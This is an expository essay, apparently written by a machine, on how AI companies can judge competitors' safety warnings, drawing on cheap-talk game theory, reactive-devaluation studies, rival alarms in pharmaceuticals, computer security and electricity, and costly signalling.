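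In a hypothetical case, a developer's competitor announces that a certain sequence of ordinary requests makes coding agents delete their users' backups. Before the announcement, the developer thought there was a one in a thousand chance that its own agent had such a flaw. The flaw would cause $60 million in damage if left unfixed and would cost $10 million to fix, so finding it in time would save $50 million. A test costs $100,000.

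Before the warning, the test was worth 0.1 percent of $50 million, or $50,000, which was too little to justify running it. If the developer then applies the heavy discount from the earlier example, a likelihood ratio of only 3, the probability rises to about 0.3 percent and the value of the test to about $150,000. The developer should now run the test, although it remains 99.7 percent sure that its agent is fine. It should not go straight to the fix, which would cost $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $180,000.

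The answer depends on how many real flaws the test would catch. If it would miss half of them, it is worth only $75,000 and the developer should not run it. The answer also depends on who pays for the damage. If four-fifths of the $60 million fell on users whom the developer would never compensate, finding the flaw would save the developer only $2 million, and the test would be worth $6,000 to it. The developer would then ignore the warning even if it believed it as much as before.

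A cynical competitor could exploit this rule by issuing false warnings to make its rivals run needless tests. Twenty false warnings would cost the developer $2 million in tests. But each one lowers the likelihood ratio of the next, and once the ratio falls below about 2, the developer in this example should stop testing. The competitor could then no longer alert anyone to a real flaw.

Barak's complaint about Grok and chemical weapons was about as easy to check as a warning can be. But no test can check a warning about systems that nobody has built, so the receiver must decide whether to do something expensive, such as pause, based only on how much it believes the warning after discounting it. An error in the discount therefore does much more harm than it would for a warning that an engineer can check in an afternoon.

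### What a biased warner can still get across

The calculations so far treat the warner's rates as fixed, like the error rates of a smoke detector. But a company chooses its words knowing that rivals will discount them, and the rivals know this. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed this situation for cheap talk. A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. They proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in part of the original proof, and the theorem stands.

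In the usual classroom example, which Dean (2017) works through in *Cheap Talk*, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here, that number is the severity of a danger. The rival wants to take exactly as much caution as the severity warrants. The warner wants the rival to take a little more, and the extra amount is the *bias*. (Dean gives the bias to the receiver, which produces the mirror image of the numbers below.) Each company's loss is the square of the difference between the caution the rival takes and the caution that company wanted.

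A warner with a bias of 0.1 cannot credibly report exact figures. If the rival took them at face value, a warner that had seen a severity of 0.5 would report 0.6 to get the caution it wants. The rival would learn to subtract 0.1, the warner would start reporting 0.7, and the figures would soon become uninformative.

Vaguer messages do survive, because exaggerating then means jumping a long way. Suppose the warner can only report "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The rival responds with the middle of the range, which is 0.15 after the milder message and 0.65 after the stronger one. A warner that has seen 0.2 wants caution of 0.3. That is much nearer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it tells the truth. A warner that has seen 0.4 wants 0.5, which is nearer to 0.65, so it also tells the truth. At exactly 0.3 the warner wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, and this is why the boundary has to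 be at 0.3. For a bias *b*, the same reasoning puts the boundary *c* at

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2b$$

A third message is impossible at this bias. Each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4, so three ranges would need at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 on a scale that is 1 long. As the bias grows, the lower of the two ranges shrinks, and it disappears at a bias of 0.25. At that bias or above, the warner cannot send a credible warning, however much it knows.

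The alarm is the less precise of the two surviving messages. It covers 70 percent of the scale, so a rival who hears it cannot tell a moderate problem from a disaster. If a catastrophe is anything above 0.8, the alarm raises its probability only from 20 percent to 29 percent. The reassurance covers the other 30 percent and rules out a catastrophe. So a company known to want its rivals slowed can be quite informative when it says something is fine.

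Stronger language would not help. Dean remarks that the messages could just as well be the names of football teams, because their meaning comes only from how the two sides use them. If a company calls every danger above 0.3 "catastrophic", its rivals will take the word to mean only "above 0.3". Dean also notes that there is always an equilibrium in which the sender sends messages at random and the receiver ignores them. Even two companies with identical goals could get stuck there, with one not listening and the other not bothering to speak carefully.

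The bias is the gap between what the warner and the rival would want done if both knew the facts, which is different from greed. A charity with nothing to sell would be biased in this sense if it counted harm to the public that the rival ignores, and the rival would discount its warnings too. A company can make money from a warning and still have almost no bias if it wants the precaution its rival would choose anyway.

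The threat of an accident that would hurt both companies can narrow the gap between how much caution each wants the rival to take. If a disaster at one lab would lead governments to shut down everyone's models, the rival has more to lose and wants more caution. The warner, meanwhile, cares more about whether the rival's caution fits the danger and relatively less about the delay. Suppose the warner gains *g* for every unit of caution the rival takes, since caution slows the rival down, and loses *w* times the square of any mismatch between the caution and the severity. It then wants caution equal to the severity plus a bias of *g*/(2*w*). If *g* is 0.2 and *w* is 1, the bias is 0.1. If the threat of a shared accident doubles *w*, the bias falls to 0.05 and the warner can credibly send three different messages instead of two, with boundaries at severities of about 0.13 and 0.47. The strongest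 alarm now raises the rival's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe to 38 percent instead of 29.

This depends on needless caution also hurting the warner, perhaps because a scare drives customers away from the whole industry or because the precaution binds everyone. If the warner would suffer from its rival's accident but not be burdened by its rival's precautions, greater exposure to the accident would make it want more of those precautions, and the gap would widen. On this reasoning, Anthropic's call for a joint pause, which would stop Anthropic too, deserves a smaller discount than its call for tighter controls on distillation, which would mostly burden others. The pause still deserves some discount because it would also keep competitors in their current ranking.

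A rival that runs its own tests is harder to fool, but it may hear vaguer warnings as a result, which would offset part of what it learns from the tests. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gave the receiver an imperfect but unbiased signal about the truth and found that the sender's messages might become less informative. This result applies only to cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that verifiable evidence belongs to a separate family of models.

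### How people treat an opponent's words

People do not discount as Bayes' rule prescribes. Psychologists have found that people tend to think less of a proposal because the other side made it, and that this effect, called *reactive devaluation*, can be large. Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, describes a street survey from the 1980s that he ran with Constance Stillinger and others. They asked American pedestrians about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to halve their long-range nuclear weapons immediately and give up the rest over about fifteen years, changing only who was said to have proposed it. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90 percent of people reacted favourably, compared with 80 percent when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44 percent when they attributed it to the Soviet leader,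 Mikhail Gorbachev, who had in fact proposed it.

In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) found the same effect in a live conflict. Israeli Jews rated a plan that their own government had written less favourably when the researchers told them it was Palestinian. In another study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. Arabs and Jewish "hawks" also thought a proposal from the dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish "doves" did not.

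Some discounting is sensible. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010), a study of Israeli attitudes to a two-state solution, notes that the belief "what is good for them is bad for us" is "not necessarily irrational". A pedestrian in California could not easily work out which country would gain from halving its missiles, so Gorbachev's support for the idea was useful evidence. The survey shows a discount of 36 points relative to the unnamed analysts, but it can't show how much of that was a mistake. A mistake is easier to see when the name changes how people read the terms themselves, a possibility that Maoz and colleagues explored in their third study. Someone who reads each clause less favourably because an enemy wrote it, and then discounts the whole plan for the same reason, has counted the same suspicion twice.

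Other experiments have tested speakers who argue against their own interest. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read the views of a criminal or a prosecutor on how much power the courts should have. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he wanted weaker courts. But according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, from which he had nothing to gain.

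Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, describes an experiment, run with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken, that separated two reasons for distrust. Participants read about a small western town whose main employer could either overhaul its waste disposal, at financial risk to itself, or change gradually and perhaps ruin the river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the overhaul. Some participants learned that he had worked with environmental interests, and others that he had worked with industry. The researchers also varied whether he spoke to company workers or to environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism.

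When the lawyer had an environmentalist past, participants thought he was sincere but expected his view of the facts to be biased. When he was speaking to environmentalists, participants suspected him of telling the audience what it wanted to hear. Each suspicion made him less persuasive than when his past or his audience gave him a reason to argue the opposite. Critics of the AI labs make the same two charges. Sacks questions Anthropic's sincerity, so proof of sincerity would answer him. It would not answer Karpf, who grants that people in the labs are sincere but does not think that this makes them right.

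Bayes' rule supports the participants' instinct. A company is reluctant to report faults in its own model because doing so is embarrassing, and that reluctance makes its reports more convincing. Suppose it reports a fault in only 45 percent of cases where one exists, but in just 1 percent of cases where none does. The likelihood ratio is 45, so a rival that initially saw a 10 percent chance of a fault should raise its estimate to 83 percent.

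In AI, it is often hard to tell whether a statement serves a company's interest. The Mythos announcement was both an admission of danger and an advertisement. Marks's concession that OpenAI and Google at least tested their models more clearly went against Anthropic's interest, because someone who only wanted to hurt Anthropic's competitors would have left it out.

The laboratory findings also have exceptions. Wood cites a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano in which a speaker who said what everyone expected of him lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker people knew nothing about. She also predicted that people would reject a message far from their own opinion even if the speaker had no reason to slant it. A rival that thinks extinction from AI is absurd might likewise reject a warning that goes strongly against the warner's own interests.

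### Would engineers do better?

None of these experiments tested engineers reading a competitor's results. Most of the participants were students or passers-by who had little at stake and could not investigate the matters they were judging. Participants in the Israeli studies had more at stake, and the devaluation appeared there too.

Technical teams may do better. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave students a message containing either two or six arguments from a likable or unlikable author. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their minds more after six arguments, regardless of whether they liked the author. Those who did not expect a discussion were swayed by whether they liked him. An engineer deciding whether a model is safe to release is more like the students who expected a discussion. Engineers can also rerun a test, whereas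 the pedestrians had no way to check the number of Soviet missiles.

But Chaiken's students had no stake in the answer. An engineer may have spent two years on the model and own shares in the company, and people who want a warning to be false can use their expertise to find faults in it. The difference between hawks and doves suggests that the discount will also vary within a company. A safety team may discount too little because it already shares the warner's worries, while the team that has to ship the product may discount too much.

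Technical skill probably helps most with findings and least with remedies. The peace plans and the arms plan were proposals for action, so they resemble a call for a pause more than a report of a vulnerability. Anyone could check Kaplan's objections to OpenAI's perplexity measure, and they would have been just as good or bad if another company had proposed it. Outsiders cannot know whether he would have looked as hard for them if a colleague had suggested the measure.

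A lab could measure how much its engineers overreact to a competitor's name. It could give half of them a competitor's report with the real name on it and the other half the same report attributed to a university, then ask them all whether the finding is worth testing. Engineers have some reason to care who wrote the report when they are deciding whether to spend $100,000 on a test, but almost none once they have rerun the experiment and obtained the same result, so any difference that remained then would be prejudice.

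## How often have rivals' alarms in other industries proved true?

A company judging a competitor's warning needs to know how often such warnings prove true, but AI companies have not been warning about each other long enough to show this. Other industries have longer records, but their rates vary widely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has turned down about nine in ten petitions against cheaper copies of existing drugs, most of which came from companies that stood to lose sales. Software makers, many of them Google's competitors, have fixed more than nine in ten of the flaws that Google's security team reported to them. Three well-known cases help explain the difference: Thomas Edison's campaign against alternating current, and two reports on faulty devices, each backed by a sponsor that appeared to have bet on a fall in the maker's share price.

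### Petitions against generic drugs

A generic drug is a copy that other companies may sell once patents and other legal protections no longer block it. Carrier and Minniti report in *Citizen Petitions* (2016) that the first generic usually costs 5 to 25 percent less than the brand, a second brings the price down to about half, and within a year the brand loses 45 to 90 percent of its market share. Delaying generics by even a few months can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the brand's maker, according to *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017).

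A brand-name drug company can try to delay a generic by filing a citizen petition, which anyone can use to ask the FDA to take or refrain from an action. The company might argue that the generic needs more tests before patients can safely take it in place of the original. Section 505(q), a law passed in 2007, covers petitions against generics awaiting approval. The FDA now has 150 days to answer these petitions, and it may not delay an approval because of one unless public health requires it.

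Carrier and Minniti looked at all 124 of the 505(q) petitions from 2011 to 2015. Brand-name companies made up 108 of the 118 petitioners. Of the 109 petitions the FDA had decided, Carrier and Minniti count 9 as granted and 100 as denied, a denial rate of 92 percent.

That figure rests partly on Carrier and Minniti's judgement, because 23 of the decisions were mixed. They read each one and classed 6 as essentially granted and 17 as essentially denied. In a typical case, Allergan and another company wanted the FDA to demand more tests from anyone copying Restasis, an eye drug. In a 45-page response, the agency refused but agreed to disclose which test methods it would accept. Carrier and Minniti reasonably call that a denial. If only outright refusals are counted, the denial rate is 76 percent, or 83 of the 109 petitions.

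The FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* covers a longer period, fiscal years 2008 to 2023, in which the agency resolved 265 of these petitions. It denied 189, granted 10 and split its decision on 58, and the petitioners withdrew the other 8. If the split decisions divide as they did in Carrier and Minniti's sample, the FDA upheld about 25 of the 257 petitions it ruled on, or one in ten. Counting every split decision as a success would raise the share to just over a quarter.

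Late petitions failed most often. In *Five Actions To Stop Citizen Petition Abuse*, Carrier (2018) reports a denial rate of 98 percent for petitions filed within six months of the expiry of a patent or other exclusive right. Bayer filed one the day before its patent on the contraceptive device Mirena expired. Late filing doesn't by itself show that a petition is unsound, since a company can hardly object to a generic before anyone has applied to sell it. But if late petitions were as sound as the others, they should have succeeded as often. The comparison is rough because the FDA granted only nine petitions of any kind in those five years.

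A petition that the FDA denies can still delay a rival's drug. The FDA approved six generics on the same day it denied petitions against them, and another 17 within the same month. Carrier and Minniti suspect that the agency was withholding approval until it had resolved the petitions. The FDA officially counts far fewer delays. It reports that six petitions from 2008 to 2015 delayed eight drugs by 9 to 138 days. The tactic seems to be fading. In fiscal 2023 the agency received four petitions, and none delayed an approval. It thinks its 2019 guidance, which promised closer scrutiny of petitioners' purposes, may have helped.

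### Why a denied petition may still be true

The FDA's denials don't show that nine in ten of these warnings were false, because they include cases in which the agency refused a request without commenting on the substance. The agency can also share a petitioner's concern but reject the action requested. Abbott, which sold the testosterone gel AndroGel, wanted new rules and more studies for competing gels. The FDA refused, but it accepted that differences between the products' labels might "cause confusion" and said it would consider them. Carrier and Minniti cite this petition as one that was in effect denied, though not formally. They are right that Abbott failed to obstruct its competitors, but it had still raised a legitimate concern.

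The FDA also turns down most petitions, whoever sends them. It granted 19 percent of brand-name companies' petitions and 28 percent of generic companies' from 2001 to 2010, according to an earlier study that Carrier and Minniti summarise. People and organisations outside the industry have won about 13 percent of the time. The petitions in these groups are not closely comparable, but the figures suggest that brand-name companies' low success rate is due more to the agency being hard to persuade than to the companies' motives. A receiver who treated the 92 percent figure as the rate at which competitors raise false alarms would discount their warnings far too much.

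One successful petition came from Lehigh Valley Technologies and Glenmark Generics in 2011. They asked the FDA to approve no new version of the painkiller oxycodone unless it met limits on impurities that might damage DNA. The agency agreed to require either such limits or studies showing that the impurities were unlikely to cause cancer. It already favored the petition's goal, having tried to reduce these impurities since 2002.

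### Google's reports on its competitors' software

Google's Project Zero is a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, including products made by competitors such as Microsoft, Apple and Samsung. Google could gain from this work by embarrassing those companies. It could also benefit legitimately from getting the flaws fixed, because many people use Google's services on those companies' devices.

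Google Project Zero (2019) sets out the team's fixed rule. The team sends the maker a detailed technical description of the flaw, and the maker has 90 days to release a fix. If the maker meets that deadline, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it publishes at the deadline, or up to 14 days later if the maker commits to finishing the fix within that time. For more than a decade before this, Google's researchers had let makers choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed.

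By July 29, 2025, the team had counted 2,131 reports that makers had either fixed or not yet dealt with, and it had published 95 flaws for which no fix was available. It puts the share fixed under deadline at 95.5 percent. The 2,131 reports exclude those that makers declined to act on, which are the most likely to have been false alarms. Schoen (2022) includes them for 2019 to 2021. Of 376 reports in that period, makers fixed 351 (93.4 percent), said they would not fix 14 (3.7 percent) and had yet to fix 11. Even if all 14 rejected reports were wrong, the team was rarely mistaken. A maker may also reject a report because the flaw is real but too minor to fix.

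A fix by the accused company is good evidence that a rival's warning was true. Microsoft has no reason to have its engineers fix a flaw that does not exist, especially when doing so would lend credibility to a Google team.

In July 2025, Google Project Zero began a trial in which it names the maker and the product within about a week of reporting a flaw but withholds the technical details (Willis, 2025). The 90-day deadline did not change. Anyone can now follow cases while they are open. The team's *Reporting Transparency* listed 107 reports for 2026 as of November 3. Makers had closed 57 of them, 54 within 90 days. Another 44 were still within the deadline, and six had passed it.

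Five of those six overdue flaws were in Google's own Pixel phones and Android software. Among reports that makers had closed or that had passed their deadline, 5 of 11 on Google's products were overdue, compared with 1 of 52 on other companies' products. The previous year's list, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*, also includes slow fixes by Google, with three flaws in BigWave, one of its components, taking about 200 days. These lists embarrass the team's own employer, which makes the team's reports on other companies more credible.

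Google's product teams do not normally see reports on other companies' software early. Google received 60 of the 376 reports, according to Schoen's figures, and only Microsoft (96) and Apple (85) received more. The rule leaves some room for favouritism. Google had extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases, once to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, a pair of flaws in computer processors. The team could also search some companies' products harder than others while giving them all the same deadline. In November 2026, 33 of the 44 reports still within the deadline were about Apple's software. Apple may have had more flaws to find, or the team may have searched its software harder.

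### Two warners who stood to gain from a falling share price

In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters and the security company MedSec published a report alleging that hackers could attack heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. Muddy Waters specialises in short selling, or betting that a company's shares will fall, and it disclosed that it had bet against St. Jude. MedSec received a licensing fee and a percentage of any profits, according to The Fiscal Times. St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10 percent on the day of the report (Pressman, 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*). Neither firm sold heart devices, but both had a competitor's motive, and a very direct one, because they would make money as soon as investors believed them.

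Part of the report's evidence against St. Jude was a set of error messages that supposedly showed a device crashing under attack. In the first outside check, researchers at the University of Michigan reproduced the messages and found that the same ones appeared when the device was not properly plugged in. Kevin Fu, who helped lead the work, told reporters that his team was not calling the report false, only "inconclusive". St. Jude called it "false and misleading" and sued for defamation.

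The report also made a more alarming claim. MedSec said that someone could reprogram the Merlin@home, a box in a patient's home that passes data from the implant to a doctor, to send dangerous commands to the implant. Muddy Waters' lawyers hired a team of specialists through the security firm Bishop Fox to test this. One of them describes the work in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*. The team first watched MedSec do it and measured the shocks with a meter. Then they opened a second box, installed MedSec's software and sent commands to an implant from several feet away. It took them less than three hours, and the boxes sold on eBay for under $30.

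The team also worked out why the attack succeeded. The implant was supposed to accept a command only if it carried a correct three-byte code, but one fixed code worked every time. The team did not show that anyone could take over the boxes remotely, and MedSec had not claimed this was possible.

Muddy Waters was paying for this confirmation, which gave sceptics reason to wait for an independent one. That came in January 2017, when the FDA and the Department of Homeland Security confirmed vulnerabilities in the Merlin@home. *FDA, DHS Find Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Heart Devices* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the department rated the problem 8.9 out of 10 for severity. Neither agency knew of any attack, and the FDA advised patients to keep using the Merlin@home.

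In April, the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2017) to Abbott, which had bought St. Jude, showed that St. Jude had evidence for part of the warning more than two years before the short sellers issued it. An outside assessment commissioned by St. Jude, dated April 2014, had identified the master key as a hazard that an attacker could exploit. St. Jude did not accurately reflect the findings in its own risk ratings.

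That August, a government advisory credited MedSec with finding flaws in the pacemakers themselves. According to ICS-CERT's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), a highly skilled attacker close to the patient could send commands or run down the battery. The pacemakers were the subject of the FDA's first recall over cybersecurity, according to RAPS, a news service for regulatory professionals. Muddy Waters had predicted that the devices might be recalled or taken off sale, but this recall was mild, since doctors could install a software update without removing the device.

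Anyone who dismissed the report because of its authors' motives would have been wrong about the danger. Everything the Michigan team said was correct, but it disproved only one piece of evidence, and the report's most serious claim depended on another. It would therefore also have been a mistake to read Michigan's findings as a refutation of the whole report.

The second case began on March 13, 2018, when CTS Labs, a little-known Israeli security company, announced 13 vulnerabilities in processors made by AMD. It had given AMD 24 hours' notice instead of the customary 90 days (Cutress, 2018, *Security Researchers Publish Ryzen Flaws, Gave AMD 24 hours Prior Notice*). Critics accused it of trying to profit from a fall in AMD's shares, SecurityWeek reported. CTS Labs kept the technical details out of its public report, so many people doubted that the flaws existed.

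However, CTS Labs had shown the details to a few outsiders. Trail of Bits' *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) confirmed that the demonstration code worked on the hardware it tested. CTS Labs had paid Trail of Bits its usual rate, but another reviewer, Check Point, took no money and had no connection with CTS Labs. Check Point Research's *Check Point Responds to AMD Flaws* (2018) calls the manner of publication "very irresponsible" but confirms that the flaws Check Point examined were valid. AMD also confirmed the vulnerabilities within days, according to CTS Labs' *CTS-Labs Response to AMD’s Initial Assessment of Vulnerabilities*.

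CTS Labs seems to have exaggerated how much the flaws mattered. An attacker could exploit them only with administrator privileges, which already give a high level of control over the machine. One researcher quoted by SecurityWeek called the report "over-hyped", and Check Point Research thought the report's wording might have misrepresented the threat from two of the flaws. CTS Labs and AMD also disagreed about whether the fixes would take months or weeks.

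In both cases, the warners were right that the flaws existed, but their claims about the consequences were weaker. That is roughly what one would expect from someone who wants a share price to fall. An engineer who checked could expose an invented flaw, but how severe a real one sounds in a description is a matter of opinion.

### Edison's campaign against alternating current

Thomas Edison's company had sold electric lighting since 1882 using low-voltage direct current, which could not travel much more than a mile economically. In 1886 George Westinghouse entered the business with alternating current. Transformers could raise its voltage to send it cheaply over long distances and then lower it for use in homes, so Edison stood to lose much of his market.

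Edison seems to have believed his own warnings. In a private letter in November 1886, he predicted that Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months of installing a system of any size. He had little commercial reason to exaggerate in private. His company's public campaign began in early 1888 with a pamphlet on the dangers of its competitors' systems.

That summer Harold Brown, a largely self-taught electrical engineer, began campaigning against alternating current after several people had died from contact with high-voltage street-lighting wires. He wanted the law to limit alternating current to 300 volts, which would have destroyed its commercial advantage. Edison let him use his laboratory. At Columbia College in July 1888, Brown subjected a dog to direct current of up to 1,000 volts, which it survived, and then killed it with alternating current at 330 volts. Members of the audience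 objected that the earlier shocks had weakened the animal. Four days later he killed three more dogs with alternating current alone. In 1889 a newspaper printed letters stolen from Brown's office that showed he had colluded with Edison's company.

Brown was right in his central finding that, at the same voltage, alternating current at ordinary supply frequencies is more dangerous to the heart than direct current. The overhead wires in the streets were also dangerous. In October 1889 a lineman died in a tangle of them in Manhattan in front of a crowd, and the city began cutting wires down. But Edison was wrong that alternating current could not be made safe enough for general use. Better insulation, buried cables and transformers kept the high voltages away from people. In 1892 his company merged into General Electric, which sold alternating-current equipment, and alternating current became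 the standard.

Engineers disagreed about whether ordinary people would come into contact with high voltage, and the answer depended on how well companies built and maintained their systems. The experiments on dogs could not have settled this. They showed that a high voltage could kill an animal wired directly to it, which few engineers doubted.

### How an honest test can favour its funder

Brown's first experiment was unfair because of the order in which he applied the shocks. Drug trials offer much subtler examples of unfair comparison, on a larger scale. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) collected 42 reports of trials that directly compared these and similar antipsychotic drugs. Drug companies sponsored 33 of them, and in 90 percent of the sponsored studies the overall result favoured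 the sponsor's drug.

Trials of the same two drugs came out differently depending on who had paid for them, so these results cannot all be right. Heres and colleagues could explain the differences without supposing that anyone had faked data. A sponsor can give the competing drug at a dose too low to work well or high enough to cause side effects. It can also choose patients who are likely to do better on its own product, pick a favourable statistical method, or emphasise the good results in the summary. Each choice may look reasonable to the people making it. An AI company that compares its competitor's model with its own makes similar choices about prompts, settings and what counts as a failure.

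Comparisons are especially open to this kind of bias. MedSec, however, claimed only that the Merlin@home could make a particular implant deliver a shock. The sponsors could not have produced that result by choosing a convenient dose. A single demonstration is enough to prove that something can happen, although it is little evidence of how often it will.

### What the true alarms had in common

You cannot tell true alarms from false ones by how much the warner stands to gain or how badly it behaves. The danger Muddy Waters described was real, even though the firm had a very direct financial interest. CTS Labs also reported genuine flaws, despite breaking the custom of its profession.

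A working demonstration is a better guide to whether a warning is true, if it bears on the point in dispute and has no innocent explanation. Project Zero, CTS Labs and MedSec all had demonstrations that met both conditions. Brown's experiments on dogs did not bear on the point in dispute, and the error messages in the St. Jude report had an innocent explanation.

Project Zero had the best record, and it is the only example of a warner whose rule applied equally to its own products. Its success may owe as much to skilled staff and narrow claims as to that rule, and the other two security warnings were true without one. Equal treatment does at least protect against proposals that mainly burden competitors. Brown's 300-volt limit would have fallen almost entirely on Edison's competitors, and a petition against a generic burdens only the generic's maker.

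Suspicious timing makes a warning only slightly less credible. Late petitions failed slightly more often than petitions in general, but the St. Jude report proved largely true even though it was timed for profit.

A lack of new data should also be a bad sign, and some of the failed petitions asked the FDA to make competitors produce evidence that the petitioner did not have. But Allergan submitted results from its own experiments on Restasis and still lost on nearly every point. Carrier and Minniti recorded how long each petition was and when it arrived, but not whether it contained new data, so their figures cannot show whether petitions with new data succeeded more often.

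Rivals who raised alarms were usually right that a specific flaw existed, less reliable about how serious it was, and least reliable about what others should do. Barak's complaint that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons is the first type of claim, while calls for an industry-wide pause are the last.

### How far these records can be trusted

Five cases are too few to support a general rate, and they are not a random sample. Edison, St. Jude and AMD are well known because their stories are dramatic. False alarms that everyone ignored leave little record, as do true ones that a competitor quietly acted on. Three of the five cases come from computer security, where claims are unusually easy to check. Muddy Waters and CTS Labs did not compete with the companies they accused, so only three of the cases involve a commercial rival.

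The two large bodies of data are also selective. The 505(q) petitions cover only drugs awaiting approval, when a brand-name company has most to gain from a delay, so they leave out warnings the company gave at other times. Project Zero reports a flaw only after its researchers have found it and can describe it in technical detail, so their mistaken suspicions are not counted.

The two success rates also measure different things. A petition succeeds if it leads a regulator to act against a third party, and a Project Zero report succeeds if the accused company fixes its own product. A true warning is much more likely to pass the second test. Averaging the two rates gives a starting estimate of about 50 percent, which describes neither drug petitions nor software flaws. A company assessing a rival's warning would do better to decide which of the two cases the warning resembles. That choice will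 affect its conclusion more than any later adjustment for the rival's motives.

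## Which costs show that a warner means what it says?

A company that gives something up to issue a warning is easier to believe, but only if a company that doubted the warning would have refused to do the same. The economist Michael Spence worked out this condition in a 1973 paper on education. If able workers find a degree easier to earn than others do, employers can use it to identify them, even if the course taught nothing useful. If everyone found it equally easy, everyone who wanted the better job would earn one, and employers would learn nothing from it. AI companies and their staff have lost sales, faced embarrassment and given up shares to make warnings, and some of those losses would have deterred someone who didn't believe the warning much more than others.

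### When a sacrifice is informative

Suppose a company warns that its new model is dangerous and holds it back for three months. Selling the model would have brought in $300 million of profit. If the company believes its warning, it expects that a release would have led to $250 million in lawsuits and repairs, so it expects to give up only $50 million by waiting. A company that does not believe the warning expects no such losses, so it expects to give up the full $300 million.

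Each company also benefits if others believe its warning, since it may gain publicity, favourable rules or slower rivals. Whether it holds the model back depends on how much those benefits are worth to it.

| Value of being believed | Sincere company's result from holding back | Insincere company's result | Who holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | −$30 million | −$280 million | Neither |
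| $100 million | +$50 million | −$200 million | Only the sincere company |
| $400 million | +$350 million | +$100 million | Both |

Holding the model back is evidence to a rival that the company means its warning only if being believed is worth between $50 million and $300 million to the company. If it is worth more, a company that doesn't believe its own warning could still profit from giving up $300 million in sales.

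Giving money away works less well. A donation of $100 million costs a sincere company and a pretender the same amount, so if both gain equally from being believed, either both will donate or neither will. A sincere company may gain more, because it also wants the danger averted. If being believed is worth $150 million to the sincere company and $80 million to the pretender, only the sincere company will donate. But to interpret the donation this way, the rival has to guess how much each kind of company cares, which is close to the question it was trying to answer.

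### Spent money, promises and things that are hard to fake

*Decoding Intentions*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes four kinds of costly signal. A company incurs a *sunk cost* at the start, for example by building a large testing facility. It *ties its hands* by making a public promise that becomes costly only if the company breaks it. *Installment costs* fall due later, as when a company accepts years of checks on how it uses its chips. *Reducible costs* come up front, but the company can offset them over time, as with research into models that people can interpret, which may also lead to a better product.

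Money a company has already spent gives it no reason to keep its word, because the money is gone whatever the company does next. A promise gives it a reason only if breaking the promise would harm the company, since a company that expects no punishment can make as many promises as it likes.

Costs paid in installments have an advantage when the benefit of a warning comes early. Suppose a pretender gains publicity worth $100 million in the first week by withholding a model, but loses $25 million in profit every week it does so. After four weeks, the publicity no longer covers the loss, and the pretender has a reason to start selling. A rival can therefore learn more from the eighth week of restraint than from the first.

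The brief counted as an installment cost Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back its first chatbot, Claude, until a competitor released something similarly capable. It contrasted this delay with the rush that followed ChatGPT. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was praising a competitor over the company she helped oversee.

Some signals are informative because they are hard to fake, whether or not they are costly. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, gives examples from animals. A gazelle that sees a predator may leap high into the air, which a slow or sick gazelle can hardly do. Poisonous frogs advertise their poison with bright colours, but harmless frogs can grow bright colours too. Rosenstock argues that cost can make up for a signal being easy to fake, provided the cost to honest signallers is not too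 high. She sees cost and difficulty of faking as serving the same function, and the gazelle's leap as an example of both.

The distinction is still useful for AI warnings, which usually contain a claim about what a model can do and a claim about what the company believes. A working attack on real software resembles the gazelle's leap, because a company without a capable model would struggle to produce one. No comparable demonstration exists for beliefs. Rosenstock says that intentions "are not the sorts of things that can be detected", so a rival has to infer them from what the company was willing to lose.

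### What Anthropic gave up by restricting Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (April 7, 2026) made both kinds of claim. It reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic said it did not plan to release the model generally. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software would use it to find and fix flaws.

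Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to groups that look after open-source software. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* gives the company's latest reported revenue at the time as $30 billion a year. At that rate, the donations equaled about 70 minutes of revenue, and the credits at most a little more than a day's.

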